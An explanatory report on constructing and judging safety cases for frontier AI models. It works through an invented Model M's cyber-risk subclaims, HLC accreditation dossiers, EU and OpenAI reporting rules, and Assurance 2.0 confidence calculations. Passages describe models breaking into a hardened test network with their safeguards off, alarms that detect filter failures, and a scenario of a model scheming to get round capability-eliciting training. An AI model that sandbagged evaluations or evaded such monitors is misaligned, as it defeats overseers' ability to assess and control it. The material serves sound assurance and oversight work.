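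The latest official finding comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

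Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The non-expert in the 2024 template has $1,000 to spend, enough for five runs at that price. A member of the public couldn't simply repeat the test, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. But an inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so these are the right conditions for judging one.

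The test had other limits. No human defenders were on duty, the goal was narrow, and a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

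These limits matter a lot for estimating the risk to real companies, but they do little to support an inability argument for either Astra model. It would be hard to argue that a model can break into a defended network by itself but can't raise a data analyst to the level of an apprentice. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show that it is safe either, because a model can fail AISI's hardest test and still greatly help a beginner.

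### The cyber branch of Model M's case

Suppose Model M is about as capable as the Astra models. Its developer has set the maximum acceptable probability of severe harm from cyber misuse at 0.0004 per year, and can no longer support the whole claim by arguing that the model is incapable of contributing to such harm. The developer lists twelve attack scenarios and tests Model M on each with the safeguards off. Model M gives serious help in nine but fails in the other three, which involve sabotaging industrial equipment on isolated networks.

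The developer then divides the cyber claim into five subclaims. In each, the developer claims that the annual probability of severe harm in a particular situation is below a stated share of the limit. All the details in this example are invented.

| Subclaim | Situation | Share | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stolen weights | Attackers run their own copy of Model M | 0.0001 | Security measures prevent theft of the weights. |
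| 2. Failed safeguards | Attackers use the developer's servers while the safeguards are down | 0.0001 | Alarms reveal a failure quickly. |
| 3. Scenarios within Model M's ability | The safeguards are working and the attack is one of the nine | 0.0001 | Filters and account checks stop attackers before they get enough help. |
| 4. Scenarios beyond Model M's ability | The safeguards are working and the attack is one of the three | 0.00005 | Model M can't give enough help. |
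| 5. Unlisted scenarios | The safeguards are working and the attack isn't on the list | 0.00005 | Monitoring reveals new kinds of attack in time to stop them. |
| Total | | 0.0004 | |

The attackers must use either their own copy or the developer's servers. On the servers, the safeguards are either working or not. If they are working, the attack is one of the nine, one of the three, or not on the list. These situations cover every possible incident, so if all five subclaims are true, the total risk is below 0.0004. But they cover every incident only because subclaim 5 includes every attack the developer failed to think of, and the developer has less evidence for subclaim 5 than for any other.

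Subclaim 2 shows why it is useful to calculate the risk early. In the earlier example, a possible unnoticed monitoring failure added 0.0005 to the risk, five times the share for this subclaim. If a second, independent alarm made such a failure a tenth as likely, the figure would fall to 0.00005, which is within the subclaim's share.

For subclaim 4, the developer can follow the template by arguing that Model M fails simulated versions of the three attacks, that the simulations are no harder than the real attacks, and that its testers got the model to perform as well as it can. It attaches the transcripts, an engineer's comparison of the simulated and real equipment, and a record of the testers' efforts to improve the results. None of this evidence produces a number as small as 0.00005, so the developer must rely on expert judgement for that figure and say so.

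Goemans and colleagues avoid this difficulty by claiming only that there is "no unacceptable cyber risk". They think tying test results to a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than the field yet has. Their caution is reasonable, but it leaves the reader to work out what "unacceptable" means.

### Evidence without an argument

Feakins and colleagues object to the part of the template that corresponds to subclaim 5. The template places three kinds of evidence directly below the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. This evidence is meant to show that the developer has adequate monitoring, will revise the safety case if new risks appear, and can take the model offline quickly. Because no argument connects the evidence to the claim, Feakins and colleagues think the template lacks a core element of a safety case, the explanation of how the evidence justifies the claim.

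The missing argument might read: "If a new kind of attack appears, the developer's monitoring will detect it. The developer will then withdraw the model before the attack does severe harm. Novel attacks therefore pose no unacceptable risk." Writing this down makes the second sentence look doubtful, since a cyberattack can do its damage in hours. The three documents might show that the developer would respond, but not that it would do so before the attack caused severe harm.

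Goemans and colleagues list fast-moving harm as a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the claim, and add that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The objection still holds, because the argument belongs in the case, where a reader would see how much depends on speed. If Model M's developer needs ten days to notice a new kind of attack and two more to act, its argument for subclaim 5 covers only attacks that take longer than twelve days to do severe harm, and it needs another argument for faster ones.

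### Starting before the model exists

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI researchers concentrate on a system's release and neglect the rest of its life. This complaint also affects how they would structure the argument, and they use GSN to sketch the kind of case they would prefer.

The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazards, a model that deceives people about its aims and a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under each hazard are arguments for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

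For the weapons hazard, they also give an example of how a developer might reduce the risk step by step. The model learns about weapons from its training data, and the developer can't remove all the relevant material. The developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this works imperfectly. It then trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering, and someone decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The GSN sketch shows how to organise such a case, but it covers only two of many hazards and takes its evidence from published research rather than from one model's records, so it doesn't show whether a developer could complete one.

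Goemans and colleagues start with a narrower case because they don't think anyone can yet write one that covers every risk over a frontier model's whole life. They hope that templates will become parts of such a case. They chose cyber risks because the near-term ones are relatively well understood, and an inability argument because it is the simplest kind and the one developers were already mostly relying on, often without spelling it out. They say that writing out even an imperfect argument helps people find exactly where they disagree. Buhl and colleagues also sketch an inability case, but don't claim that it would be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems.

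Developers also can't gather some of the evidence until they can test the trained model, but they can write much of the argument before then. Model M's developer could have drafted its five subclaims before training and marked most of them as undeveloped. It would have seen how much subclaim 3 depends on filters, and might have decided to keep some attack code out of the training data.

### Reusable parts

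Few AI teams have much experience writing safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) proposes standard claims, arguments and kinds of evidence that a team can combine. Most of the researchers work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency.

A review of 112 studies found three common faults. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than another without saying how well the other had been checked. Many didn't explain how they judged the quality of their evidence, for example whether it was recent or independent. At most about 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and decisions after release.

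The proposed templates therefore require the author to name any comparator or threshold, give criteria for good evidence, and list the changes that would make a new check necessary. Lee and colleagues also want authors to state what kind of reasoning each argument uses, which would help a reader of Model M's case know what to check. Subclaim 4 generalises from tests, so the reader should ask whether the tests cover enough. Subclaim 2 depends on the design of the alarms, so the reader should ask whether one fault could disable both.

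Their "intrinsic" category needs splitting, however, because it covers both arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability and arguments that its training makes it refuse. A user may be able to talk a model out of refusing, which wouldn't help if the model lacked the ability. In Model M's case, inability belongs in subclaim 4, and trained refusals with the safeguards in subclaim 3.

Lee and colleagues also combine the parts into four patterns, for abilities that emerge in testing, comparisons where nobody knows the right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on several thresholds. They tried the comparison pattern on a pilot system for assessing bids for government contracts, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic bids, the average inconsistency was 2.8% between a human and the AI and 3.0% between two humans. The acceptance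 threshold was 5%.

From this they argue that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. The consistency figures support a much narrower claim, since two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The 5% threshold would also have accepted a process less consistent than the two humans. But because the template required them to state their comparator and threshold, a reader can spot this without asking for more documents.

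## Assembling the documents for each standard

Model M's developer now knows which claims need evidence. Someone still has to find the documents, attach each one to the right claim and leave out the rest. College accreditation is a useful example of this process. HLC, an American accreditor, publishes its procedure in detail, and Saint Louis University has put its narrative and HLC's verdict online.

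### How HLC organises a dossier

HLC's current criteria took effect in September 2025. The four criteria in its *Resource Guide 2026* (2026) require a college to have a clear mission, act with integrity, take responsibility for the quality of its teaching, and have the resources and planning to keep operating. HLC divides them into 18 "core components", most a single sentence long.

HLC usually limits the narrative, called the Assurance Argument, to 35,000 or 40,000 words, depending on the kind of review. The college links each document in its Evidence File to particular words in the narrative, and a link can open the document at a particular page. According to HLC's software guide, *Assurance Argument*, reviewers can't open a document unless the narrative links to it. This is a good rule for any dossier because it makes the author decide what each document is for.

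Most of the evidence has to be in PDF files because the argument is a snapshot and live web pages change, as HLC explains in its *2025 Criteria For Accreditation FAQs*. AI developers have the same problem with internal dashboards. If Model M's case links to a dashboard of filter results, a reviewer who opens it in June may see different figures from the ones the author relied on in January.

HLC also adds material that the college didn't choose, including earlier reviewers' reports, official letters and public comments, which makes it harder for the college to leave out an old problem. But HLC presumes that colleges follow a list of "Assumed Practices", such as having a conflict-of-interest policy and publishing accurate data. Reviewers check these only in certain cases, such as when a college is seeking accreditation for the first time or when something else in the file gives them a reason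 to. This keeps dossiers shorter, but it means relying on statements that nobody has checked recently.

Accreditation runs on a ten-year cycle, with a review in the fourth year and a fuller one in the tenth. A team of peer reviewers rates each component of a criterion "met", "met with concerns" or "not met". If any component is "not met", the college fails the whole criterion. "Met with concerns" still counts as compliance, although the college has to improve something. The team can recommend monitoring, a sanction such as probation, or the withdrawal of accreditation.

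The college may correct factual errors in the team's draft. It then normally has 14 days to respond to the final report before a separate body decides what to do. For colleges on HLC's Open Pathway, the fourth-year review usually involves no site visit. If the team finds every criterion met and recommends no monitoring, HLC's staff accept the report.

### One standard from start to finish

Saint Louis University had its fourth-year review in November 2025. HLC later published the university's argument as one of four examples in *New: Sample Assurance Arguments*, and warned that supplying similar evidence does not guarantee any particular outcome.

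Component 3.E requires a college to assess what its students learn and to use the results to improve its programmes. In 2020 the university had approved a single general curriculum for all its undergraduates, called the Core, but it hadn't fully introduced it by its 2021 review. HLC therefore asked the university to return with evidence of an effective plan for assessing the Core, and with what it had learned.

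Saint Louis University's *Assurance Argument* (2025) starts with the degree programmes. Every programme has a plan for assessing what its students learn, and 96% of those expected to report on 2024–25 had done so. A university committee reviews only about a third of the reports each year because it lacks the capacity for more.

The Core is meant to give students nine abilities, such as communicating in writing, speech and images. To assess one of them, the university takes a random sample of students and asks instructors for examples of those students' work. About ten staff practise using the marking scheme until they agree, then rate the work. A committee spends the next year writing a report with recommendations, and the year after that acting on them. By the time of the review, the university had finished three of these reports and one account of what it had done in response. It linked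 all four to the narrative, along with templates, committee web pages and course lists.

The university also acknowledges in the narrative that when it asked for students' work, some instructors replied that they hadn't known their course was part of the assessment. The university approves courses for the Core, not the people who teach them, so an instructor who took over an approved course might never hear about the assessment. The university now emails every Core instructor at the start of each semester and requires departments to pass on the approved proposal.

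This admission is some of the best evidence in the entry, since it shows that the process found a real fault and that the university acted on it. It is less clear whether the teaching improved. The changes to the Core that the narrative describes mostly concern communication with instructors and the assessment process, and it gives no before-and-after measurement of what students learned. It does link to examples of programmes that made a change and checked the result, but the public can't open them. Only HLC's review team has access to the linked documents, according to Saint Louis University's *Institutional Accreditation (HLC)*.

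The five reviewers spoke online with the president, the assessment director and the official responsible for accreditation, and asked for further documents. In HLC's *Team Report* (2025), they rated 3.E "met" and considered HLC's earlier request satisfied. They also described the assessment of the Core as "still maturing". The university wouldn't begin to assess two of the nine abilities until 2026–27, and the team thought later cycles would be important for judging whether the process worked. On 12 December, HLC (2025) told the university that the review was complete and the team had recommended no monitoring.

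The rating and the reservation are compatible, because HLC allows a component to be "met" when there is room for improvement but no need for monitoring. Still, anyone who read only the rating would miss the reservation. Even in the full report, under a different component, the team writes that the university's committee and assessment director review the annual programme reports but doesn't mention that they review only about a third of them each year. A careful reader of any summary should therefore check the documents behind it.

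### The European Model Report

The closest thing to this dossier in AI is the Safety and Security Model Report, which developers write under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission published the Code's safety and security chapter on 10 July 2025, according to *Evaluation Cards* (2026). The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", a category in the EU's AI Act meant to capture the most capable models. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but they may comply in some other way.

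*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes two of the Code's requirements for the report that would be useful in any assurance case for a frontier model. The developer must describe past and expected uses of the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also outline the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. If Model M's developer plans to give the model new tools in March, a reviewer can ask whether tests from the previous November will still be informative.

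The Code also requires safeguards, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the Code's examples. They include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and opening access gradually, starting with vetted users. A developer could use this list to check for obvious safeguards it has missed, but having them all in place wouldn't show that any of them worked.

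The full report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The public usually has to rely on whatever else the developer publishes.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it described as applying relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). Some documents meet requirements in two sets of rules, under a different name in each.

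| Set of rules | Company-wide policy | Report on a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | The Frontier Governance Framework itself | Transparency Report |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety and Security Framework, with the Frontier Governance Framework as its public summary | Safety and Security Model Report |

OpenAI treats the two reports in the right-hand column as one document, which records the results of its risk assessment and its safeguards. In its framework, OpenAI doesn't say who receives this document, but says it publishes details of the assessments in system cards or other reports when it launches a model.

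OpenAI sorts a model's abilities into three tiers of increasing danger, with a separate set of tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The company treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may later bring out more. It also considers other evidence, such as outside experts' attempts to misuse the model and monitoring after release.

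OpenAI then documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, which is the part that most resembles a safety case. The justification must include reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it might stop holding. For Model M, one condition might be a rival releasing a tool for getting round filters. Recording these conditions in advance gives reviewers something to watch for and makes it harder for the developer to explain the problem away afterwards.

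The company promises to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something, such as further training or a serious incident, has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risk. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

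The framework is more specific about what OpenAI will document than about who will check it. OpenAI says it "may" seek outside experts' views, and that its justification will draw on them "as available and appropriate", so a complete report could rest entirely on OpenAI's own evidence. Because the framework covers the whole company, readers have to look elsewhere to judge the evidence for a particular model.

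### Five questions to ask about a document

The first test of a document is whether it bears on the claim. If the claim would be just as well supported without the document, it doesn't belong there. An information security certificate might help to show that Model M's weights are hard to steal, but it has nothing to do with whether the main filter blocks harmful requests.

It also matters who produced the document. In the 2022 financial year, the accountants KPMG found twelve deficiencies in an audit that bears on Saint Louis University's federally funded research, and classed the university as high-risk. The next year's audit listed two research findings, and the following year's listed none. Reviewers have more reason to believe the later audits than a statement by the university that its controls had improved, because the same auditors had already reported bad news. But a document isn't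 reliable just because an outsider produced it. If Model M's developer hires a testing company, the reader should ask who chose the tests and whether the developer could change the report or stop its publication.

The version of the model that a document describes also matters. The claim about Model M covers version 1.2 with its safeguards on. A test of version 1.1 supports that claim only if someone explains why the differences don't matter. A test of version 1.2 with the safeguards off could help show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but it doesn't measure how well the filter works. Every test report should therefore state the version, the date, the safeguards in place and the tools the model had.

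A reviewer must also be able to check the document. At Saint Louis University, a senior advisory council circulates an agenda but keeps no minutes, so a reviewer can learn what its members were due to discuss but not what they said. The minutes of the university's board and its committees are more useful. They show that the athletics committee voted on a matter on 27 February 2025 and the full board voted on it the next day, so anyone with access to them can confirm that the votes took place in the right order. An AI test score on its own is much like the agenda, because a reviewer can't check it without at least a sample of the questions and the model's answers, and the rules for marking them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting evaluations in developers' model reports.

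Finally, the reader needs to know what the author has removed.

### Redaction

HLC's redaction rule covers personal information. A college should leave out documents it doesn't need if they contain personal details, and black out the details in the rest where possible. If this would make a document useless as evidence, the college leaves the details in and labels the document clearly. HLC can put evidence ahead of privacy here because only its reviewers will see the file.

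AI developers have more to hide, often for good reasons. A full report on Model M's biology tests could help someone make a pathogen, and a full description of its filter could help someone get past it. Developers also want to protect trade secrets. But an outsider can't tell whether a redaction hides dangerous information or an embarrassing result. Suppose the public version reads, "The filter blocked most harmful requests, except [removed]." The developer might have removed a technical detail about one obscure attack, or the fact that the filter fails to block harmful requests in Spanish.

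The developer can often remove dangerous details from a document and keep the evidence. For example, it could withhold the wording of dangerous requests and still publish how many a filter blocked, in which languages and on which subjects. Where it can't, it should state what kind of information is missing, why, who has read the full version, and whether the conclusion depends on it. If it does, the public version shows only that the developer claims to have the evidence. An independent reader can partly make up for this by reading the full version, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did with one developer's unredacted report, but everyone else then has to trust that reader as well as the developer.

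### How a complete file can mislead

A file can have a document for every standard and still leave the important questions open. The most common reason is probably that the author has offered proof that a procedure exists as proof that it works. HLC's component 2.A requires the university's actions to show that people follow its policies. To explain why the university met this requirement, the reviewers mention clear and well-organised handbooks, two years of audited accounts, and a service for reporting ethical concerns anonymously. The accounts give some evidence of how the university behaves. The handbooks and the reporting service show that it has rules and a way to complain when someone breaks them, but people could still be breaking them regularly. The university may well have supplied better evidence, but the reviewers don't mention it in their published reasons.

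The gap was wide in the Core, where some instructors admitted that they didn't know their courses were part of the assessment. Until then, a reviewer could have read the approved proposal for each of those courses and found nothing wrong. HLC does ask for both kinds of evidence in at least one area, telling colleges to define what they mean by shared governance and to show how they practise it.

Another failure is to supply more documents than anyone can read properly. Saint Louis University lists more than 70 sources for the component on student support, most of them web pages, including one for its art museum. At ten minutes each, they would take a reviewer about twelve hours, and there are 17 other components. A web page for a tutoring service shows that the service exists, but the standard also requires that services address students' needs. A reviewer would learn more about that from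 one page showing how many students came and whether their marks improved. In a safety case, a large file can also hide the one document that matters. An inquiry into a fatal accident found that a long safety case had done little for safety.

The last failure is harder to see because every entry may be sound. Under one component, HLC's reviewers judged whether Saint Louis University had enough staff, citing a count of its teachers from autumn 2024. Under another, they judged its finances and credited it with savings from job cuts, larger efficiencies in teaching and the removal of vacant posts. They didn't consider in either explanation whether the university still had enough teachers after the cuts. Nothing in the report suggests that it didn't, but a team that rates each component separately can easily overlook such a question.

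The same could happen with Model M. Suppose its developer lends a copy to a cloud computing company for speed tests. The entry on security covers the weights in the developer's own data centres, and the entry on safeguards covers the public service. Both entries could be accurate even though the lent copy has neither the security nor the filter. To find gaps like this, someone should check where every copy of the model is, who can use it and which entry covers it. Even if the file is complete and accurate, people may still dispute the standards.

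### A sample entry for Model M

Suppose a regulator has published a list of standards for frontier models, and the seventh requires a developer to detect the failure of any safeguard soon enough to prevent severe harm. This standard corresponds to subclaim 2 in the cyber branch of Model M's case, which covers attacks while the safeguards are down. The standard, documents and figures here are invented. The developer's entry for its main filter might read as follows:

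> Two alarms monitor the main filter on Model M version 1.2. The first sends the filter harmful test requests every minute and sounds if one gets through. The second runs on separate equipment and sounds if any request reaches the model without passing through the filter. In November 2026, our security team disabled or weakened the filter 40 times on a copy of the public service, without warning the staff who run the alarms. At least one alarm sounded within ten minutes in 38 of the drills (document 7.1, page 4). In the other two, the filter was still running but had stopped blocking harmful requests in Portuguese, and neither alarm had sounded when we ended the drills after six hours. The first alarm had been sending its test requests only in English. It now sends them every minute in each of 30 languages, and when we repeated the two failed drills, it sounded within ten minutes both times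 (document 7.2, page 2). We have not tested failures that affect only other languages. An outside engineer looked for a single fault that would disable both alarms and found none (document 7.3, page 11).

The developer attaches a table that answers the five questions for each document.

| Document | What it supports | Who produced it | Model version | What a reviewer can check | What is missing |
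|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Drill report | The alarms caught 38 of 40 failures | Security team, which doesn't run the alarms | 1.2 | Alarm logs for all 40 drills | Wording of the harmful requests |
| 7.2 Repeat drills | The change fixed the two missed failures | The team that runs the first alarm | 1.2 | Alarm logs for both drills | Nothing |
| 7.3 Design review | No single fault disables both alarms | Engineer paid by the developer | 1.1 | Design drawings | Locations of the servers |

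The developer has left out its 60-page incident response policy because the policy describes only what staff are supposed to do. It has included the two failed drills, and readers can learn more about the alarms from those than from the 38 successful ones.

With the details side by side, a reviewer can find the weak points quickly. The design review describes version 1.1 and predates the change to the first alarm, so the engineer needs to review the design again. The team that made the repair also tested it, and only twice. The drills show how soon an alarm sounds, but nothing in the entry shows how long staff take to respond or how much harm an attacker could do in the meantime. The developer would need another document for that, perhaps a record of how long staff took to shut off access in each drill.

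On HLC's scale, a reviewer might rate the entry "met with concerns", which would count as compliance. That rule is sensible for a college that has several years to improve its courses. An attacker could exploit Model M sooner than that, so the reviewer should probably insist on the missing response times before the release.

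## Working out how much confidence the case deserves

Suppose Model M's developer adds the missing response times and finishes its file. The developer now claims in the case that severe harm from cyber misuse has an annual probability below 0.0004. Someone still has to judge how likely that claim is to be true.

### Risk and confidence

Risk and confidence are easy to mix up because people express both as probabilities. Suppose two engineers each say that a bridge has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing this year. One has spent a month measuring it, and the other has driven across it once. They claim the same risk, but the first engineer's estimate deserves far more confidence.

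Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use a coin to explain the difference between risk and confidence. If you toss a fair coin 100 times, you can't know how many heads you will get. If a stranger hands you the coin, you also don't know whether it is fair. The risk in a safety case is like the uncertainty about the tosses, while confidence depends on how much you know about the coin. More evidence can raise confidence without making the system any safer.

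A developer can also raise confidence in a safety case just by claiming less. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of a given loss is below some figure, which is easier to believe. So "we are 95% confident in our safety case" means little unless the reader knows the exact claim.

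Published standards for aircraft software and car electronics specify how much checking each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have checked enough.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, an American research institute, designed Assurance 2.0 as a stricter way to build and check assurance cases. Its main rule is that people should examine the logic and the objections before anyone calculates a probability.

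Working out confidence starts with the inferences. Each step between claims should be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. This usually requires a side-claim, such as "there is no third way in" for Model M's filter, which the author must also support. If nobody can make a step deductive, the author can mark the gap by adding a side-claim and leaving it visibly unsupported.

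Evidence needs a different check, because even a well-run test can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose Model M fails a simulated attack on an isolated industrial network. Suppose also, with invented figures, that a model without the ability would fail 95% of the time, and a model with the ability but poor tools would fail 60% of the time. The ratio is only about 1.6, so the failure should raise confidence that Model M lacks the ability from 50% to 61%. If the testers had spent a month improving the tools, a capable model might have failed only 5% of the time. The ratio would then be 19, and the same failure would raise confidence from 50% to 95%.

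Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating these ratios, and think that rough judgements such as "high" and "low" are often enough. Once the evidence is strong enough, the case's author treats the claim it supports as true and uses it in the rest of the argument. Barrett and colleagues observe that the method doesn't include a threshold for "strong enough", so each team has to set its own.

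The team then looks for defeaters, which Barrett and colleagues divide into three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a customer having got Model M to write working sabotage code. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as half the test transcripts having come from an older version. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the simulated network was harder to attack than a real power station, the test results could be accurate and still fail to show that real power stations are safe.

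People who have built a case tend to notice whatever supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the case's authors imagine it has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. They also provide a checklist, which includes checking for words that change meaning between claims. For instance, "uplift" might mean a large improvement in an attacker's ability near the top of the argument and any improvement at all lower down. Reviewers from outside the company may find defeaters that the case's authors missed.

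The team must either refute each defeater or accept that it is right and change the system or the argument. When the alarm drills showed that Model M's filter could stop working in Portuguese without anyone noticing, the developer changed the alarm and repeated the drills. Until the team settles a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. This rule is strict, but a high average score for the other claims can't make up for an unsupported one.

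Some doubts will remain. Engineers might design a system to survive two faults and have good reason to expect no more, but a third is always possible. The team has to record such a doubt, consider how likely and how serious it is, and consciously decide whether to accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, also want teams to count small doubts, because ten might be acceptable when a hundred are not. For example, failing to test Model M's alarms in one rare language may leave only a small doubt, but the doubt would be large if a hundred such languages were untested.

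The work ends when no credible doubts remain that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) call such a case "indefeasible" in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. They warn that this may be unachievable for AI, because a system that learned its behaviour may lack the kind of design that gives engineers reasons to believe it is safe. The warning applies most to the parts of Model M's case about what the model can or will do. The model's alarms and access controls are ordinary engineering, and a team could examine them much as it would those of any other computer system.

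Measuring confidence by counting the defeaters a team has resolved can mislead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, describes a proposal to report the number of defeaters resolved alongside the total found. By this measure, a lazy team that found two defeaters and resolved both would look better than a careful team that resolved 38 out of 40.

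### A trial on a cyber case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to Goemans and colleagues' cyber inability template. They focused on the part about new kinds of attack, where Feakins and colleagues had complained that no argument connected the evidence to the claim. To supply the missing argument, Barrett and colleagues added a hypothetical claim that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline.

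They divided the seven days into three stages and added a side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay. They also raised two defeaters: attackers have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks, and managers under pressure to keep the product running may ignore the shutdown plan. Then they gave every part an illustrative probability.

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
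|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The paper assumes 80% confidence that there would be no delay between stages. Multiplying the four confidence levels gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 17%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gives zero. The inputs are made up, so neither result is evidence about a real company's monitoring. The paper also calculates that to be 95% confident in this small fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. A full case has many more parts, so each would need even higher confidence.

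Barrett and colleagues found it hard to see where such numbers could come from. For example, no test can directly show how likely executives are to switch off a profitable model. They tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were closer than the human forecasters' to how often events actually happened.

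They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the template was to be right. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model would scheme to get round the extra training meant to reveal its abilities, at 19%. Ten repeat runs produced similar answers, which shows the method is repeatable. But copies of one model may all share the same mistake, and questions about world events are a poor test of whether the model understands cyber defences. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, possibly with help from AI.

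The risk from new kinds of attack was even harder to assess. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk that monitoring will miss one, but this depends on attacks the developer can't predict. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into limiting the damage from surprises, but they don't resolve how to assess the risk.

They still recommend Assurance 2.0 or a similar method as models become more dangerous, along with common guidelines for assessing confidence and having outsiders search for defeaters. They trust the numbers more for comparisons than as a final score. In their example, refuting the defeater about unnoticed attacks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the one about managers would raise it only to 20%.

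Their formula for deciding which defeater to investigate first is less convincing. It adds the probability that a defeater is right to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divides by the effort required. In the example, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65 and the gains only 0.08 and 0.03, so the gains hardly affect the order. A defeater that is probably right but barely matters could rank first. They suggest trying different weights, which would help if the team chose them before seeing the ranking.

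### Five subclaims at 95%

Model M's cyber claim has five subclaims, each stating that the risk in one situation is below its share of the limit. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each subclaim. If the subclaims are independent, its confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

If a developer is 95% confident in each of five subclaims but doesn't know how they depend on one another, it can only say that its confidence that all five are true should be between 75% and 95%. The range can be worked out by picturing 100 equally likely possibilities, given what the developer knows, with each subclaim false in five of them. If no two subclaims are ever false together, at least one is false in 25 of the 100, so the developer can be only 75% confident that all five are true. If all five are false in the same five possibilities, it can be 95% confident.

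In general, the lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the doubts (or zero, if that is negative), and the upper limit is the confidence in the least certain subclaim. The sum is exact only when no two of the doubts can be right at once. Barrett and colleagues incorrectly write that the doubts add up when they are independent.

The doubts about Model M probably overlap, because several subclaims rely on the same monitoring team. This moves the figure towards 95%, but it also means that if one subclaim is false, others probably are too. The developer should therefore report the shared dependence along with the percentage. The total risk could still be below 0.0004 with one subclaim false if the other risks were well below their shares, so confidence in the cyber claim can be higher than confidence that all five subclaims are true.

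In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either multiplying confidence or adding up doubts as a general method. Both methods lower confidence as an argument gets longer, even when the author has added claims to make the reasoning more careful. They now choose the calculation based on how the subclaims support the claim.

| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Example from Bloomfield and Rushby |
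|---|---|---|
| They give independent reasons for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | Doubts of 5% and 10% leave 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5% |
| Each covers a different part of the risk | Average the confidence, weighted by each part's share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Multiply the confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones are true | 48%, 81% and 56% give 21.8% |

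The last example comes from Barrett and colleagues and omits their side-claim about delays. So the new approach explains why multiplying was right in that case, but it doesn't fix their argument.

Model M's subclaims each cover a different part of the risk, and the developer has promised that all five risks are below their shares at the same time. Reporting a range of 75% to 95% is safer than reporting the subclaims' average of 95%, because the average doesn't show how likely it is that the whole promise holds.

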